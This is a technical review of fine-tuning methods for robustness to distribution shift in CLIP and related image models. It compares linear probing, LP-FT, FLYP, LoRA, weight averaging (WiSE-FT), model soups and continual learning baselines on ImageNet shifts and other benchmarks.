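Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Protection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that fine-tuning also damaged CLIP's features. They fine-tuned CLIP on DomainNet's photographs and saved the network at several points. For each saved network, they froze the features and trained a new head on labelled images from a target domain such as sketches. The new heads became less accurate as fine-tuning went on, which showed that the features had become less useful for the target domain. No choice of head can repair that loss, whereas in the two-dimensional example a new head trained on OOD data would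 fully repair the error because the OOD feature is intact.

A good starting head may also protect the pretrained features only temporarily. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) studies small nonlinear networks on tasks that require features missing from pretraining. In this setting, linear probing does not find the ideal weights for the pretrained features even with unlimited data, so the fine-tuning stage of LP-FT still starts with an error to correct. In the paper's experiments, LP-FT distorted the features about as much as full fine-tuning did, enough to harm test performance. LP-FT is therefore a strong baseline when the pretrained features nearly suffice, but it offers no guarantee when the task requires new ones.

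### When full fine-tuning beats a frozen model

In the ten-shift experiment, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two datasets, CIFAR-10.1 (by 9.6 points) and ImageNet-V2 (by 1.8 points). Their creators closely followed the original collection procedures, so the OOD images resemble the training images, and features that improve on ID data improve on OOD data too.

Full fine-tuning also beats linear probing OOD when the pretrained features are weak. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with MoCo-v1 in place of MoCo-v2. MoCo-v1 is an older network, and its ImageNet accuracy is 10% worse. Full fine-tuning now scored 96% ID and 71% OOD, while linear probing scored 92% and 66%.

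Whether fine-tuning beats a frozen probe can also depend on the pretrained model, even for the same kind of data. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with frozen probes on recordings of brain activity. Fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 conditions. It lowered EEGPT's accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, with an average loss of 5.1 points across all 24, but raised CBraMod's in 19 of 25, with an average gain of 5.9 points. These are not specifically tests of OOD accuracy, but they show why a comparison should include both baselines, since either can be the weaker one.

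### Simpler ways to protect the features

If the problem is a poorly initialised head, other remedies should work too. Kumar and colleagues tried three on Living-17. The first trains the head at ten times the learning rate of the other layers, so that the head learns before the features change much. The second penalises the distance between the encoder's weights and their pretrained values, an idea from continual learning. The third, side-tuning, freezes the pretrained network, trains a second network and adds its features to the frozen ones.

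| Method | ID (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 92.4 | 58.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.7 |
| Full fine-tuning with a faster head | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| Full fine-tuning with a weight penalty | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| Side-tuning | 95.5 | 81.0 |
| Linear probing | 96.5 | 82.2 |
| LP-FT | 97.8 | 82.6 |

All three remedies raised OOD accuracy by 2 to 3 points over full fine-tuning, but none matched linear probing. The weight penalty still fell short after the team tried 30 settings for it, compared with only six for LP-FT. On Living-17, changing one learning rate gains nearly 3 points over full fine-tuning, so a new method that gained 3 points would look more successful than it is if it were compared only with full fine-tuning.

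LP-FT does not always have the highest OOD accuracy. With a pretrained CLIP ViT-B/16 model, linear probing scored 87.6% OOD on Living-17, compared with 86.1% for LP-FT and 81.5% for full fine-tuning. LP-FT was still slightly more accurate on ID data, so the choice between it and linear probing depends on whether ID or OOD accuracy matters more.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

Another baseline that takes little compute, for models such as CLIP, is to fine-tune on the pretraining task. Goyal and colleagues called this method FLYP, for "finetune like you pretrain". FLYP writes each image's class name into a sentence, then trains both the image and text encoders on these image-sentence pairs with CLIP's original loss. The finished model classifies images as a zero-shot model does. Ordinary fine-tuning instead discards the text encoder and trains a classifier, which is a different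 task from pretraining.

Goyal and colleagues compared FLYP with all four minimum baselines, using the same CLIP ViT-B/16 model and selecting settings on ID data. For ImageNet, the OOD score is the average over the usual five test sets. For iWildCam, the scores are F1, and for FMoW, the OOD score is the accuracy in the worst region.

| Method | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
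|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Linear probing | 79.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 34.7 | 68.4 | 40.4 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |

Averaged over the seven OOD test sets, FLYP beat full fine-tuning by 4.2 points, but it beat LP-FT, a two-stage schedule with the ordinary loss, by less than 0.1 points. FLYP's ID accuracy was 1.2 points higher than LP-FT's on average, and its OOD lead grew when Goyal and colleagues averaged each model's weights with those of the zero-shot model.

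"Finetune Like You Pretrain" also tested which part of FLYP mattered. Training both encoders with an ordinary classification loss lowered the iWildCam scores by 2 points ID and 0.6 OOD. Keeping FLYP's loss but freezing the text encoder lowered them by 2.5 points ID and 1.3 OOD. The 95% confidence interval for FLYP's OOD score on iWildCam is ±1.2 points, so these ablations are stronger evidence about ID accuracy than about OOD accuracy.

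The ranking of the minimum baselines in the table also depends on the task. On the ImageNet shifts, linear probing beats full fine-tuning by 2.4 points, but the frozen model beats both. CLIP's features are much less suitable for iWildCam and FMoW, where full fine-tuning beats linear probing by 3.9 and 8.7 points. Kumar and colleagues found that linear probing did better on their own version of FMoW, but their network had been pretrained on satellite images.

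### Training only a few parameters

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning lies between linear probing and full fine-tuning because it changes the features but trains few parameters. BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that a network's layers add to their outputs. LoRA freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product of two narrow trainable matrices. Their shared inner dimension, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, LoRA with rank 8 trains about 12,000 parameters instead of 590,000. Adapter methods insert small trainable modules between the existing layers.

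*Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted CLIP ViT-B/16 to ImageNet with 100 images per class. Full fine-tuning scored 75.0% on ImageNet and averaged 42.5% on the out-of-distribution test sets ImageNet-V2, -R, -Sketch and -A. BitFit scored 75.3% and 55.4%, and LoRA scored 76.6% and 55.9%. All eight parameter-efficient methods tested beat full fine-tuning by 12 to 14 points out of distribution, with about the same or slightly higher accuracy on ImageNet.

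Despite the large margin of 13 points, all eight methods seem to have left the model less accurate on OOD data than it was at the start. Zero-shot CLIP of this size averages 59.5% on the same four sets, according to Morelli and colleagues. The methods' advantage also disappeared when Mai and colleagues applied weight averaging, since averaged full fine-tuning did better on both ID and OOD data.

Raising LoRA's rank moves its results away from those of the starting model and towards those of full fine-tuning. When Tan and colleagues adapted CLIP to all of ImageNet, raising the rank from 2 to 32 increased ID accuracy from 75.8% to 79.6% and reduced average OOD accuracy from 59.0% to 56.9%. Full fine-tuning scored 81.5% ID and 53.8% OOD. LoRA appears robust in this experiment partly because it learned less. On DomainNet, LoRA did not protect OOD accuracy. It scored 50.2%, compared with 50.8%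 for full fine-tuning and 54.7% for the untouched model. Tan and colleagues list only one learning rate, which may not have suited LoRA.

Xia (2026), in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, compared LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same four learning rates. On a dataset of pet breeds, LoRA's accuracy was 19.1% at the lowest rate and 91.9% at the highest, slightly above the best result for full fine-tuning, 91.2%. Xia then tested the adapted image encoders on CIFAR-100, a different task, using only class names. Accuracy there was 60.2% before adaptation. At each method's best setting for the pet task, it fell to 51.9% with LoRA and 5.0% with full fine-tuning. With a suitable learning rate, LoRA can therefore learn a task well and still forget much less than full fine-tuning. These results measure how well the model keeps other abilities,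 not its OOD accuracy on the task it learned.

In another comparison, OOD accuracy was similar for every strategy except linear probing. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) compared full fine-tuning, linear probing, LoRA, BitFit and three other parameter-efficient methods. They trained a vision transformer on one of DomainNet's six domains at a time and tested it on the other five. Average OOD accuracy ranged from 61% for linear probing to 73% for full fine-tuning.

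Kumar and colleagues found the reverse on DomainNet, where linear probing beat full fine-tuning by 24 points. The difference in pretrained models probably explains much of the disagreement. Kumar and colleagues used CLIP, whose training data included many drawings, and warned that results might differ for a model pretrained only on ImageNet. The 2025 experiments used a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which consists mainly of photographs, so its frozen features were poorly suited to recognising sketches and clip art.

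The 2025 comparison also calls for caution because it reports the highest OOD score that each model reached at any point in training, as measured on the test data, so any later decline is left out. In five of the six domains, linear probing did best at the highest learning rate available to it, which suggests that a higher one might have improved it. The result is good evidence that parameter-efficient methods don't automatically protect OOD accuracy, but weaker evidence that linear probing is a poor choice.

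### What a win over full fine-tuning shows

As the SAE-FT example showed, a method's margin over full fine-tuning depends on how good the fine-tuning run was. Full fine-tuning results vary even more across three papers that report them for CLIP ViT-B/16 on all of ImageNet.

| Source of the result | ImageNet (ID) | V2 | R | Sketch | A | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 40.5 | 27.8 | 48.1 |
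| Tan and colleagues | 81.5 | 70.9 | 65.3 | 45.8 | 36.9 | 54.7 |
| Morelli and colleagues, from an earlier paper | 81.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Zero-shot model, for comparison | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 59.5 |

The three fine-tuned models are within half a point of each other on ImageNet and within a point on ImageNet-V2, but their accuracy on ImageNet-R varies by almost 19 points. Good ID accuracy therefore doesn't show that a fine-tuning baseline is strong. The model that started with a random head has the lowest scores, as the distortion argument would predict, though the papers also differ in learning rate and batch size.

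Such differences also change published margins. FLYP beats full fine-tuning by 5.4 points of OOD accuracy on the ImageNet shifts in the paper that introduced it, but by only 1.5 points in Morelli and colleagues' table, which leaves out ObjectNet and uses the stronger baseline.

Beating full fine-tuning shows only that a method did less harm, or more good, than one training run. The untouched model, a frozen encoder or a better starting head might have done as well. How much this matters depends on the task. In the experiments of Goyal and colleagues, full fine-tuning was the weakest of the four minimum baselines on the ImageNet shifts, so beating it proved little. On iWildCam it had the highest OOD score of the four, so any method that beat it also beat the other three.

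## Averaging weights with the pretrained model

One reason why full fine-tuning is a weak baseline is that a few lines of code can improve it after training has ended. Wortsman and colleagues call their version of weight averaging WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning". If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights, the new weights are

(1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁,

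where a is a number from 0 to 1. The formula applies to each weight separately, including those of the head. Both models therefore need the same architecture, and the pretrained one needs a head for the new classes, which CLIP gets from the class names. The step requires no further training, and the merged model costs no more to run than either parent.

### The curve between the two models

Wortsman and colleagues tested a in steps of 0.05. These are some of their results for CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet, in percent.

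| a | ImageNet (ID) | Average of the five OOD sets | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 58.1 | 61.9 | 49.8 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 62.5 | 68.7 | 54.2 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 53.8 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 72.8 | 52.2 |
| 0.6 | 82.4 | 61.9 | 72.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 60.6 | 73.2 | 47.4 |
| 0.8 | 82.5 | 58.9 | 72.8 | 44.6 |
| 1 (fully fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 53.8 | 70.9 | 36.7 |

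These points form an arch on a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy. Both accuracies rise until a = 0.4, where OOD accuracy peaks. ID accuracy keeps rising until about 0.7, and after that both fall. The merged model has higher ID and OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning at every tested value of a from 0.5 to 0.95.

In 2021, WiSE-FT improved OOD accuracy on these sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier work. Wortsman and colleagues could not match the curve by changing the learning rate or the length of training, or by penalising distance from the pretrained weights. Some later methods don't clearly beat it either. FLYP scores 60.2% OOD, and at the ID accuracy Goyal and colleagues report for it, full fine-tuning with averaging scores between 59.8% and 61.4%. Their LP-FT result falls below the curve. These figures come from different fine-tuning runs, so differences of a point or less mean little.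 But they show why a method that easily beats full fine-tuning may not beat full fine-tuning with averaging.

### Why the average can beat both parents

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually destroys them. If the networks were trained from separate random starting points, the result is typically no better than guessing. Fine-tuning is different because it starts from θ₀ and seems to stay in the same region of low error. Wortsman and colleagues found that, on ImageNet and all five OOD sets, the merged model was at least as accurate as

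(1 − a) × (zero-shot accuracy) + a × (fine-tuned accuracy).

This is the accuracy of picking one of the two parents at random for each image. In the table, a random choice at a = 0.5 would give 56.0% OOD accuracy, while the merged model scores 63.0%.

A low-error path explains why the merged model still works, but not why it beats both of the original models. The proposed explanation is that the two models make different errors. Wortsman and colleagues studied this in the simpler case where only the head is trained. Because the features are then identical, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the class scores. They found that each head was more confident on the kind of data where it was more accurate. When the two heads disagreed, the merged model's prediction more often matched the fine-tuned head's on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and the zero-shot head's on the other OOD sets.

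With full fine-tuning, averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging scores, so this explanation is only an analogy, but the two often give similar results. *DaWin* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 79.0% ID and 51.8% OOD accuracy from combining the outputs of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 models. Averaging their weights gave 79.1% and 51.0%, with half the computation per image.

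### When an equal average fails

Wortsman and colleagues recommend a = 0.5 when nothing is known about the target data, but their results for other pretrained models show that this choice sometimes has a drawback. These models include ALIGN and BASIC, which resemble CLIP, and a ViT-H model pretrained on JFT-300M, a large collection of labelled images.

| Model | Zero-shot ID / OOD (%) | Fully fine-tuned ID / OOD (%) | a = 0.5 ID / OOD (%) |
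|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| ViT-H | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

The equal average lowered ID accuracy by 1.9 points on ALIGN and 2.5 on ViT-H, and on BASIC-L its OOD accuracy was slightly below the pretrained model's. The averaged model fell further behind the pretrained model on YTBB-Robust, which tests consistency across video frames. Training a new head lowered CLIP's score there from 95.8% to 66.5%, and averaging raised it to 89.7%, still about 6 points below the pretrained model.

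A weak starting model can cause the opposite problem. On iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP does badly, Morelli and colleagues report OOD F1 scores for CLIP ViT-B/16 of 30.8 at a = 0.5 and 33.1 at the best value, a = 0.8. Both are below their figure for full fine-tuning, 35.6, but that figure came from another paper. Setting a = 1 would return the fine-tuned parent, so the parent used for averaging was probably weaker than the baseline in the table. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging at a = 0.5 raised a larger CLIP model's OOD score on iWildCam from 39.9 to 46.1. A low zero-shot score is therefore a warning sign, but averaging can still help.

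Averaging failed more clearly on medical images. In *T3* (Imam, Wang and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning CLIP to classify blood cells raised its ID accuracy from 16.2% to 98.7%. A fixed average of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights scored 24.2%, far below the 57.4% expected from choosing one of the two models at random. Error clearly did not stay low along the path between them.

### Model soups

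Averaging can also combine several fine-tuned models. The usual practice is to fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best run and discard the rest. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) instead averages the weights of these runs into a single model, called a soup. The runs all start from the same pretrained model, but its weights are not included in the average.

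A uniform soup averages every run. A greedy soup is more selective:

1. Rank the runs by accuracy on held-out ID data.
2. Start the soup with the best run.
3. Add the next run to the average, and keep it only if held-out accuracy does not fall.
4. Repeat until every run has had a turn.

The greedy soup can't be worse than the best single run on the held-out data. A uniform soup has no such guarantee, because runs with a high learning rate can end up in a different low-error region and make the averaged model less accurate. Both were tested on 72 fine-tuning runs of CLIP ViT-B/32.

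| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average of the five OOD sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run on ImageNet | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Second-best run | 79.9 | 43.9 |
| Uniform soup (72 runs) | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup (5 runs selected) | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Averaged outputs of all runs | 81.2 | 50.8 |

Both soups improved OOD accuracy by about 3 points or more over the best single run, without using OOD data for selection. The gains on ImageNet were smaller for a model pretrained on ImageNet-22k than for CLIP and ALIGN.

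A soup takes little compute to run but a lot to train. It is fair to compare it with the best of the same 72 runs, since both need the whole search, but not with a method trained once. Oh and colleagues list a greedy soup from 48 runs at 80.4% ID and 50.8% OOD accuracy. A single run averaged with the zero-shot model reached 79.1% and 51.0%, so the other 47 runs improved ID accuracy but not OOD accuracy.

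### Choosing the coefficient by image or by layer

The best value of a differs between test sets, and presumably between images. Oh and colleagues used the true test labels to measure how much accuracy could improve if a were set for each test set or each image. With a single value chosen on ID data, their CLIP ViT-B/32 averaged 51.0% OOD accuracy. Using the best value for each test set raised this to 55.0%, and setting it for each image raised it to 60.6%.

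Their practical method, DaWin, replaces the labels with each model's uncertainty. For each image, it computes the entropy of both models' class probabilities, which is low when a model is confident. If H₀ is the zero-shot model's entropy and H₁ the fine-tuned model's, then

a = exp(−H₁) / (exp(−H₀) + exp(−H₁)).

For example, entropies of 1.0 for the pretrained model and 0.2 for the fine-tuned model give a = 0.69, so the more confident fine-tuned model gets more weight. To save computation, DaWin sorts the images into a few groups with similar coefficients and builds one merged model for each group.

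DaWin beat WiSE-FT by 2.7 to 3.3 points OOD on three sizes of CLIP but was 0.1 to 0.4 points worse ID. Part of the OOD margin may come from how Oh and colleagues chose WiSE-FT's coefficient. They used ID validation data, which tends to give high values. In the ViT-B/16 sweep by Wortsman and colleagues, the values with the best ID accuracy (0.65 to 0.75) were 1.6 to 3.2 points less accurate OOD than a = 0.5. The choice of coefficient can't explain the whole margin, because Oh and colleagues also plotted WiSE-FT at nine values of a, and DaWin lies above that curve. But DaWin also uses more information than WiSE-FT, because by default it corrects its coefficients with the whole unlabelled test set. A user who classifies images as they arrive can't do this.

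DaWin did badly on the medical images, averaging 14.2% OOD on blood cells, compared with 61.2% for the fine-tuned model. T3, the rule Imam and colleagues propose, sets the coefficient by how strongly the two models disagree, with an adjustment when one of them is very confident. Across four kinds of medical image, its batch version averaged 58.2% OOD, against 55.0% for the fine-tuned models and 41.8% for fixed averages. Almost all of the gain over fine-tuning came from retinal photographs, where the fixed average (55.4%) and the pretrained model (55.1%) did about as well as T3 (55.8%). T3 roughly matched the fine-tuned model on the other three kinds, so its main benefit here was avoiding the worse of the two models.

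Other work varies a within the network. *RoFt-Mol* (2025) sets one coefficient per layer in models of molecules, guided by validation loss. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) merges two continual learning checkpoints and fits 499 coefficients, one for each block of weights, starting from 0.5. A version with a coefficient for every weight fitted its data better but retrieved slightly fewer correct items on the test, apparently because it overfitted.

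Choosing coefficients per image can beat using a fixed one on the ImageNet shifts, but it requires extra computation and access to the test images. The evidence for per-layer coefficients is less informative about OOD accuracy. A fixed a = 0.5 still works in new settings. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), it raised one retrieval score on a held-out bird dataset from 71.6% to 82.3% and slightly raised the score on the adaptation dataset. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to language models trained on reasoning problems.

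### Rules for a fair comparison

**A fair comparison applies averaging to every method or to none.** The formula doesn't depend on how the fine-tuned weights were obtained, as *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) points out before applying it to its own method. If only the new method is averaged, its margin over the others includes the benefit of averaging. Averaging can even reverse a ranking, as it did when Mai and colleagues applied it to both full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods.

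A paper can fairly omit averaging from its baselines, but this limits what it can conclude. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) compares its penalty with full fine-tuning, FLYP and five other regularisation methods, but not with WiSE-FT. Its results can show that the penalty is a better regulariser, but not that it beats averaging.

Some methods average with the pretrained weights implicitly. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights, μ, and update it at each step to βμ + (1 − β)θ, where θ is the current weights. If μ starts at the pretrained weights, they still make up a share β^T of μ after T steps. Wortsman and colleagues show that this is equivalent to applying WiSE-FT with a = 1 − β^T to a running average without that initial share. With β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, a is 0.63. A baseline without such a running average therefore needs WiSE-FT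 for a fair comparison with these methods.

**The value of a should not be chosen on OOD test data.** For CLIP ViT-B/16, picking the best a separately for each OOD set would raise average accuracy by about 1 point over a fixed a = 0.5, a larger difference than the gap between many published methods. Xue and Xu (2026), in *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, tried ten values for a model that searches fashion catalogues and kept the one with the largest worst-case margin over two baselines on the evaluation benchmarks. They call this standard practice and argue that tuning one number can hardly overfit. But on their main OOD benchmark, the final model's recall was 28.6%, against 28.3% for the strongest competitor, and selection alone could produce a lead that small.

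Fixing a = 0.5 avoids the problem for new test sets. The choice is not entirely independent of results on the five ImageNet sets, because Wortsman and colleagues had seen those results when they recommended it.

In the ViT-B/16 table, a = 0.4 gives 2.9 points higher OOD accuracy than a = 0.7 and 2.1 points lower ID accuracy. Both models come from the same fine-tuning run, but if two papers presented them under different names, the first might look like a more robust method. An experimenter can avoid this mistake by sweeping a for every method and comparing the resulting curves at equal ID accuracy.

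Comparing with WiSE-FT at only one value of a can also hide a real advantage. SAE-FT beats WiSE-FT at a = 0.5 by only 0.2 points on average across four OOD sets, but its ID accuracy is also higher, at 82.9% compared with 81.7%. Raising a to 0.65 brings WiSE-FT to 82.6% ID accuracy and lowers its OOD average from 64.4% to 62.8%. SAE-FT therefore leads by 1.8 points in OOD accuracy when ID accuracy is nearly equal, and the plain L2 penalty does almost as well.

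## Continual learning methods as baselines

Continual learning methods try to prevent damage to a model during fine-tuning, whereas weight averaging repairs it afterward. Researchers developed these methods for models that learn several tasks in sequence, because training on a new task often destroys a model's ability to do earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Pretraining and adaptation form a sequence of two tasks. If OOD accuracy falls because adaptation overwrites pretrained knowledge, continual learning methods that limit overwriting should preserve that accuracy. A new robustness method therefore has to outperform these older methods to show that its gains come from a new idea.

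### What each method adds to the training loss

L2-SP penalises distance from the starting point, hence the "SP". If w⁰ stands for the pretrained weights and w for the current ones, it adds

(α/2)‖w − w⁰‖²

to the loss, where α sets the strength of the penalty. A new head has no pretrained values to return to, so it gets ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2020), in *A baseline regularization scheme for transfer learning with convolutional neural networks*, recommend L2-SP as the standard baseline for new transfer methods. They argue that ordinary weight decay doesn't suit the pretrained layers, because pulling those weights towards zero also pulls them away from what pretraining found. The weight penalty that Kumar and colleagues tried on Living-17 was of the L2-SP kind. The plain L2 penalty in the SAE-FT comparison was not, since it acts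 on image vectors instead of weights.

EWC, short for elastic weight consolidation, uses the same distance but protects some weights more than others:

(α/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ(wⱼ − wⱼ⁰)².

Fⱼ is the Fisher information of weight j, which measures how strongly the weight affects the pretrained model's predictions on old data. To estimate it, the experimenter runs old inputs through the pretrained model and computes the gradient of each class's log probability with respect to the weight. Fⱼ is the average of the squared gradients, with each class counted in proportion to the probability the model gives it. If α is 1 and training moves two weights by 0.1 each, a weight with a Fisher value of 4 adds 0.02 to the penalty, while one with a value of 0.01 adds only 0.00005 and is almost free to change.

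Learning without forgetting (LwF) constrains the model's outputs instead of its weights. It is a form of output distillation in which the original model is the teacher. Before training, the experimenter records the original model's predictions on the new images. The loss combines the ordinary loss on the new labels with a penalty for departing from the recorded predictions.

Replay keeps examples from earlier training and mixes them into the new batches, so the model continues to practise the old task.

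| Method | What it holds in place | Old data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | All pretrained weights equally | None |
| EWC | The weights that matter most to old predictions | Old inputs, without labels, before training starts |
| LwF | The old model's outputs on new images | None, but it needs the old head |
| Replay | Accuracy on stored examples | Old examples with their labels or captions, throughout training |

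These requirements limit which methods can be used. OpenAI's training data for CLIP is private, so outside researchers can't replay it and must compute EWC's Fisher values on substitute images. Papers should name the substitute, because the values then show which weights matter for those images rather than for the pretraining data. CLIP models trained on the public LAION collections don't have this problem. L2-SP and LwF work with any model whose weights are available, and CLIP's zero-shot head can serve as the old head for LwF.

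### The ImageNet-RIB benchmark

*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the current version of the ImageNet-RIB paper, compares EWC and LwF with full fine-tuning and weight averaging. It excludes other continual learning methods because the pretraining data was not accessible. The benchmark uses eight variants of ImageNet: V2, A, R, Sketch, ObjectNet, Cartoon, Drawing and C.

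1. Measure the pretrained model's accuracy on all eight sets.
2. Fine-tune it on one of them.
3. Measure accuracy on the other seven, and average the change from the pretrained model.
4. Repeat until each set has served once as the adaptation data.

If A(i, j) is the accuracy on set j after fine-tuning on set i, and A₀(j) is the pretrained model's accuracy on set j, the score for one round is

RIᵢ = (1/7) Σ_{j≠i} [A(i, j) − A₀(j)].

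The final score, mRI, is the mean of the scores from the eight rounds. It is relative robustness averaged over 56 pairs of adaptation and test sets, and an unadapted model scores zero.

The table gives mRI in percentage points for four ViT-B/16 models. All four had also been trained on ImageNet before the experiment, including the OpenAI and LAION-2B models, which began as CLIP models. WiSE-FT uses a = 0.5, and the soup is an equally weighted average of the pretrained model and the three models produced by full fine-tuning, EWC and LwF.

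| Method | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | OpenAI | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.7 | −12.5 |
| LwF | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.1 | −33.9 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
| Four-model soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −16.0 | −17.9 |

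On the ImageNet-1K model, EWC and LwF more than doubled the gain from full fine-tuning, but WiSE-FT did better than both without changing training. The soup added 0.3 points but needed three fine-tuning runs instead of one. Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds and found standard errors of at most 0.2 points for this model, so the main differences are not noise. Excluding the three rounds affected by leaked validation images (Cartoon, Drawing and C) leaves the order unchanged, with means of 0.7 for full fine-tuning, 2.7 for EWC, 2.9 for LwF, 3.5 for WiSE-FT and 3.7 for the soup.

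The ranking is different for the OpenAI model. EWC removed two thirds of the accuracy loss from full fine-tuning, LwF removed very little, and linear probing beat both by a wide margin. Every method still scored below zero, so the untouched model did best on average on the other seven sets. EWC doesn't reliably help on smaller models either. On a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, it scored −8.9, compared with −5.2 for full fine-tuning and +1.2 for WiSE-FT.

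Some of EWC's advantage comes from learning less. The ImageNet-1K model classified 38.0% of the ImageNet-R training images correctly before adaptation. Adapting it to ImageNet-R raised this to 98.4% with full fine-tuning and 97.3% with LwF, but only 65.3% with EWC. WiSE-FT beat EWC on this model, with 71.2% on the same images and a better mRI. On the OpenAI model, EWC and WiSE-FT fitted ImageNet-R about equally well, at 90.9% and 89.9%, and EWC lost less accuracy on other datasets. These ImageNet-R accuracies are weak evidence of ID accuracy on new images, because the main benchmark holds no images back from training.

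### What tuning changes

Hwang and colleagues ran every method in the table on all four models with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a learning rate of 0.001 and ten epochs. They chose these settings because they are standard for ImageNet classifiers. Papers that fine-tune CLIP, including those that introduced WiSE-FT and FLYP, use the optimiser AdamW with a learning rate around 0.00001. In an appendix, Hwang and colleagues repeat full fine-tuning with AdamW and the lower learning rate, both for the models above and for CLIP models with no prior ImageNet training and a zero-shot head.

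| Starting model | Full fine-tuning, SGD | EWC, SGD | Soup, SGD | Full fine-tuning, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, trained on ImageNet | −38.0 | −12.7 | −16.0 | −5.7 |
| LAION-2B, trained on ImageNet | −38.1 | −12.5 | −17.9 | −4.8 |
| LAION-2B, zero-shot head | −37.4 | −13.1 | −18.9 | −2.6 |

Changing the optimiser and learning rate improved OOD accuracy more than any continual learning method did. Full fine-tuning with AdamW beat EWC with SGD by 7 to 10 points, and it still fitted more than 99% of the training images. EWC's 25-point lead over full fine-tuning on the OpenAI model was therefore mostly due to baseline settings that suited that model poorly. EWC and LwF might also improve with AdamW, but the appendix covers only full fine-tuning, so the ranking under suitable settings is unknown.

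Lowering the learning rate alone was not enough. With SGD at rates down to 0.00005 and 25 epochs, the LAION-2B model forgot more slowly, but by the time it had fitted the new data, it had again lost far more accuracy than the ImageNet-21K model. AdamW at a rate of 0.001 did worse than SGD, with a loss of 56.1 points on the LAION-2B model. Weight decay also increased the loss, as the argument for L2-SP would predict, from 38.1 points without it to 59.3 at the highest setting.

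The new setting also changes the paper's most surprising result, that models with the largest pretraining sets end up least accurate. With SGD, the zero-shot LAION-2B model fell from an average of 53.5% to 16.1%, below the OpenAI and LAION-400M CLIP models. With AdamW it ended at about 51%, above both. Part of the pattern remains, since the web-trained models still lose more accuracy than the ImageNet ones, but a user who tunes the learning rate need not avoid the LAION-2B model for this reason.

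Training every method for the same ten epochs also affected the scores. In another appendix, Hwang and colleagues held back a fifth of each adaptation set, trained for up to 25 epochs and kept the epoch that did best on the held-back images. For the ImageNet-1K model, that was on average epoch 4 for full fine-tuning and epoch 18 for EWC, so ten epochs had been too many for full fine-tuning and too few for EWC. Full fine-tuning's score rose from 1.3 to 2.8, EWC's from 2.8 to 3.6 and LwF's from 3.1 to 4.0. EWC's lead over full fine-tuning shrank from 1.5 points to 0.8. Choosing the epoch this way didn't help on the LAION-2B model.

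LoRA's results are another reason for caution about shared settings. The OpenAI model classified 62.6% of ImageNet-C correctly before training on those images, but only roughly 41% after training on them with LoRA. With the zero-shot LAION-2B model, LoRA's mRI was −52.5, compared with −3.6 in the main table.

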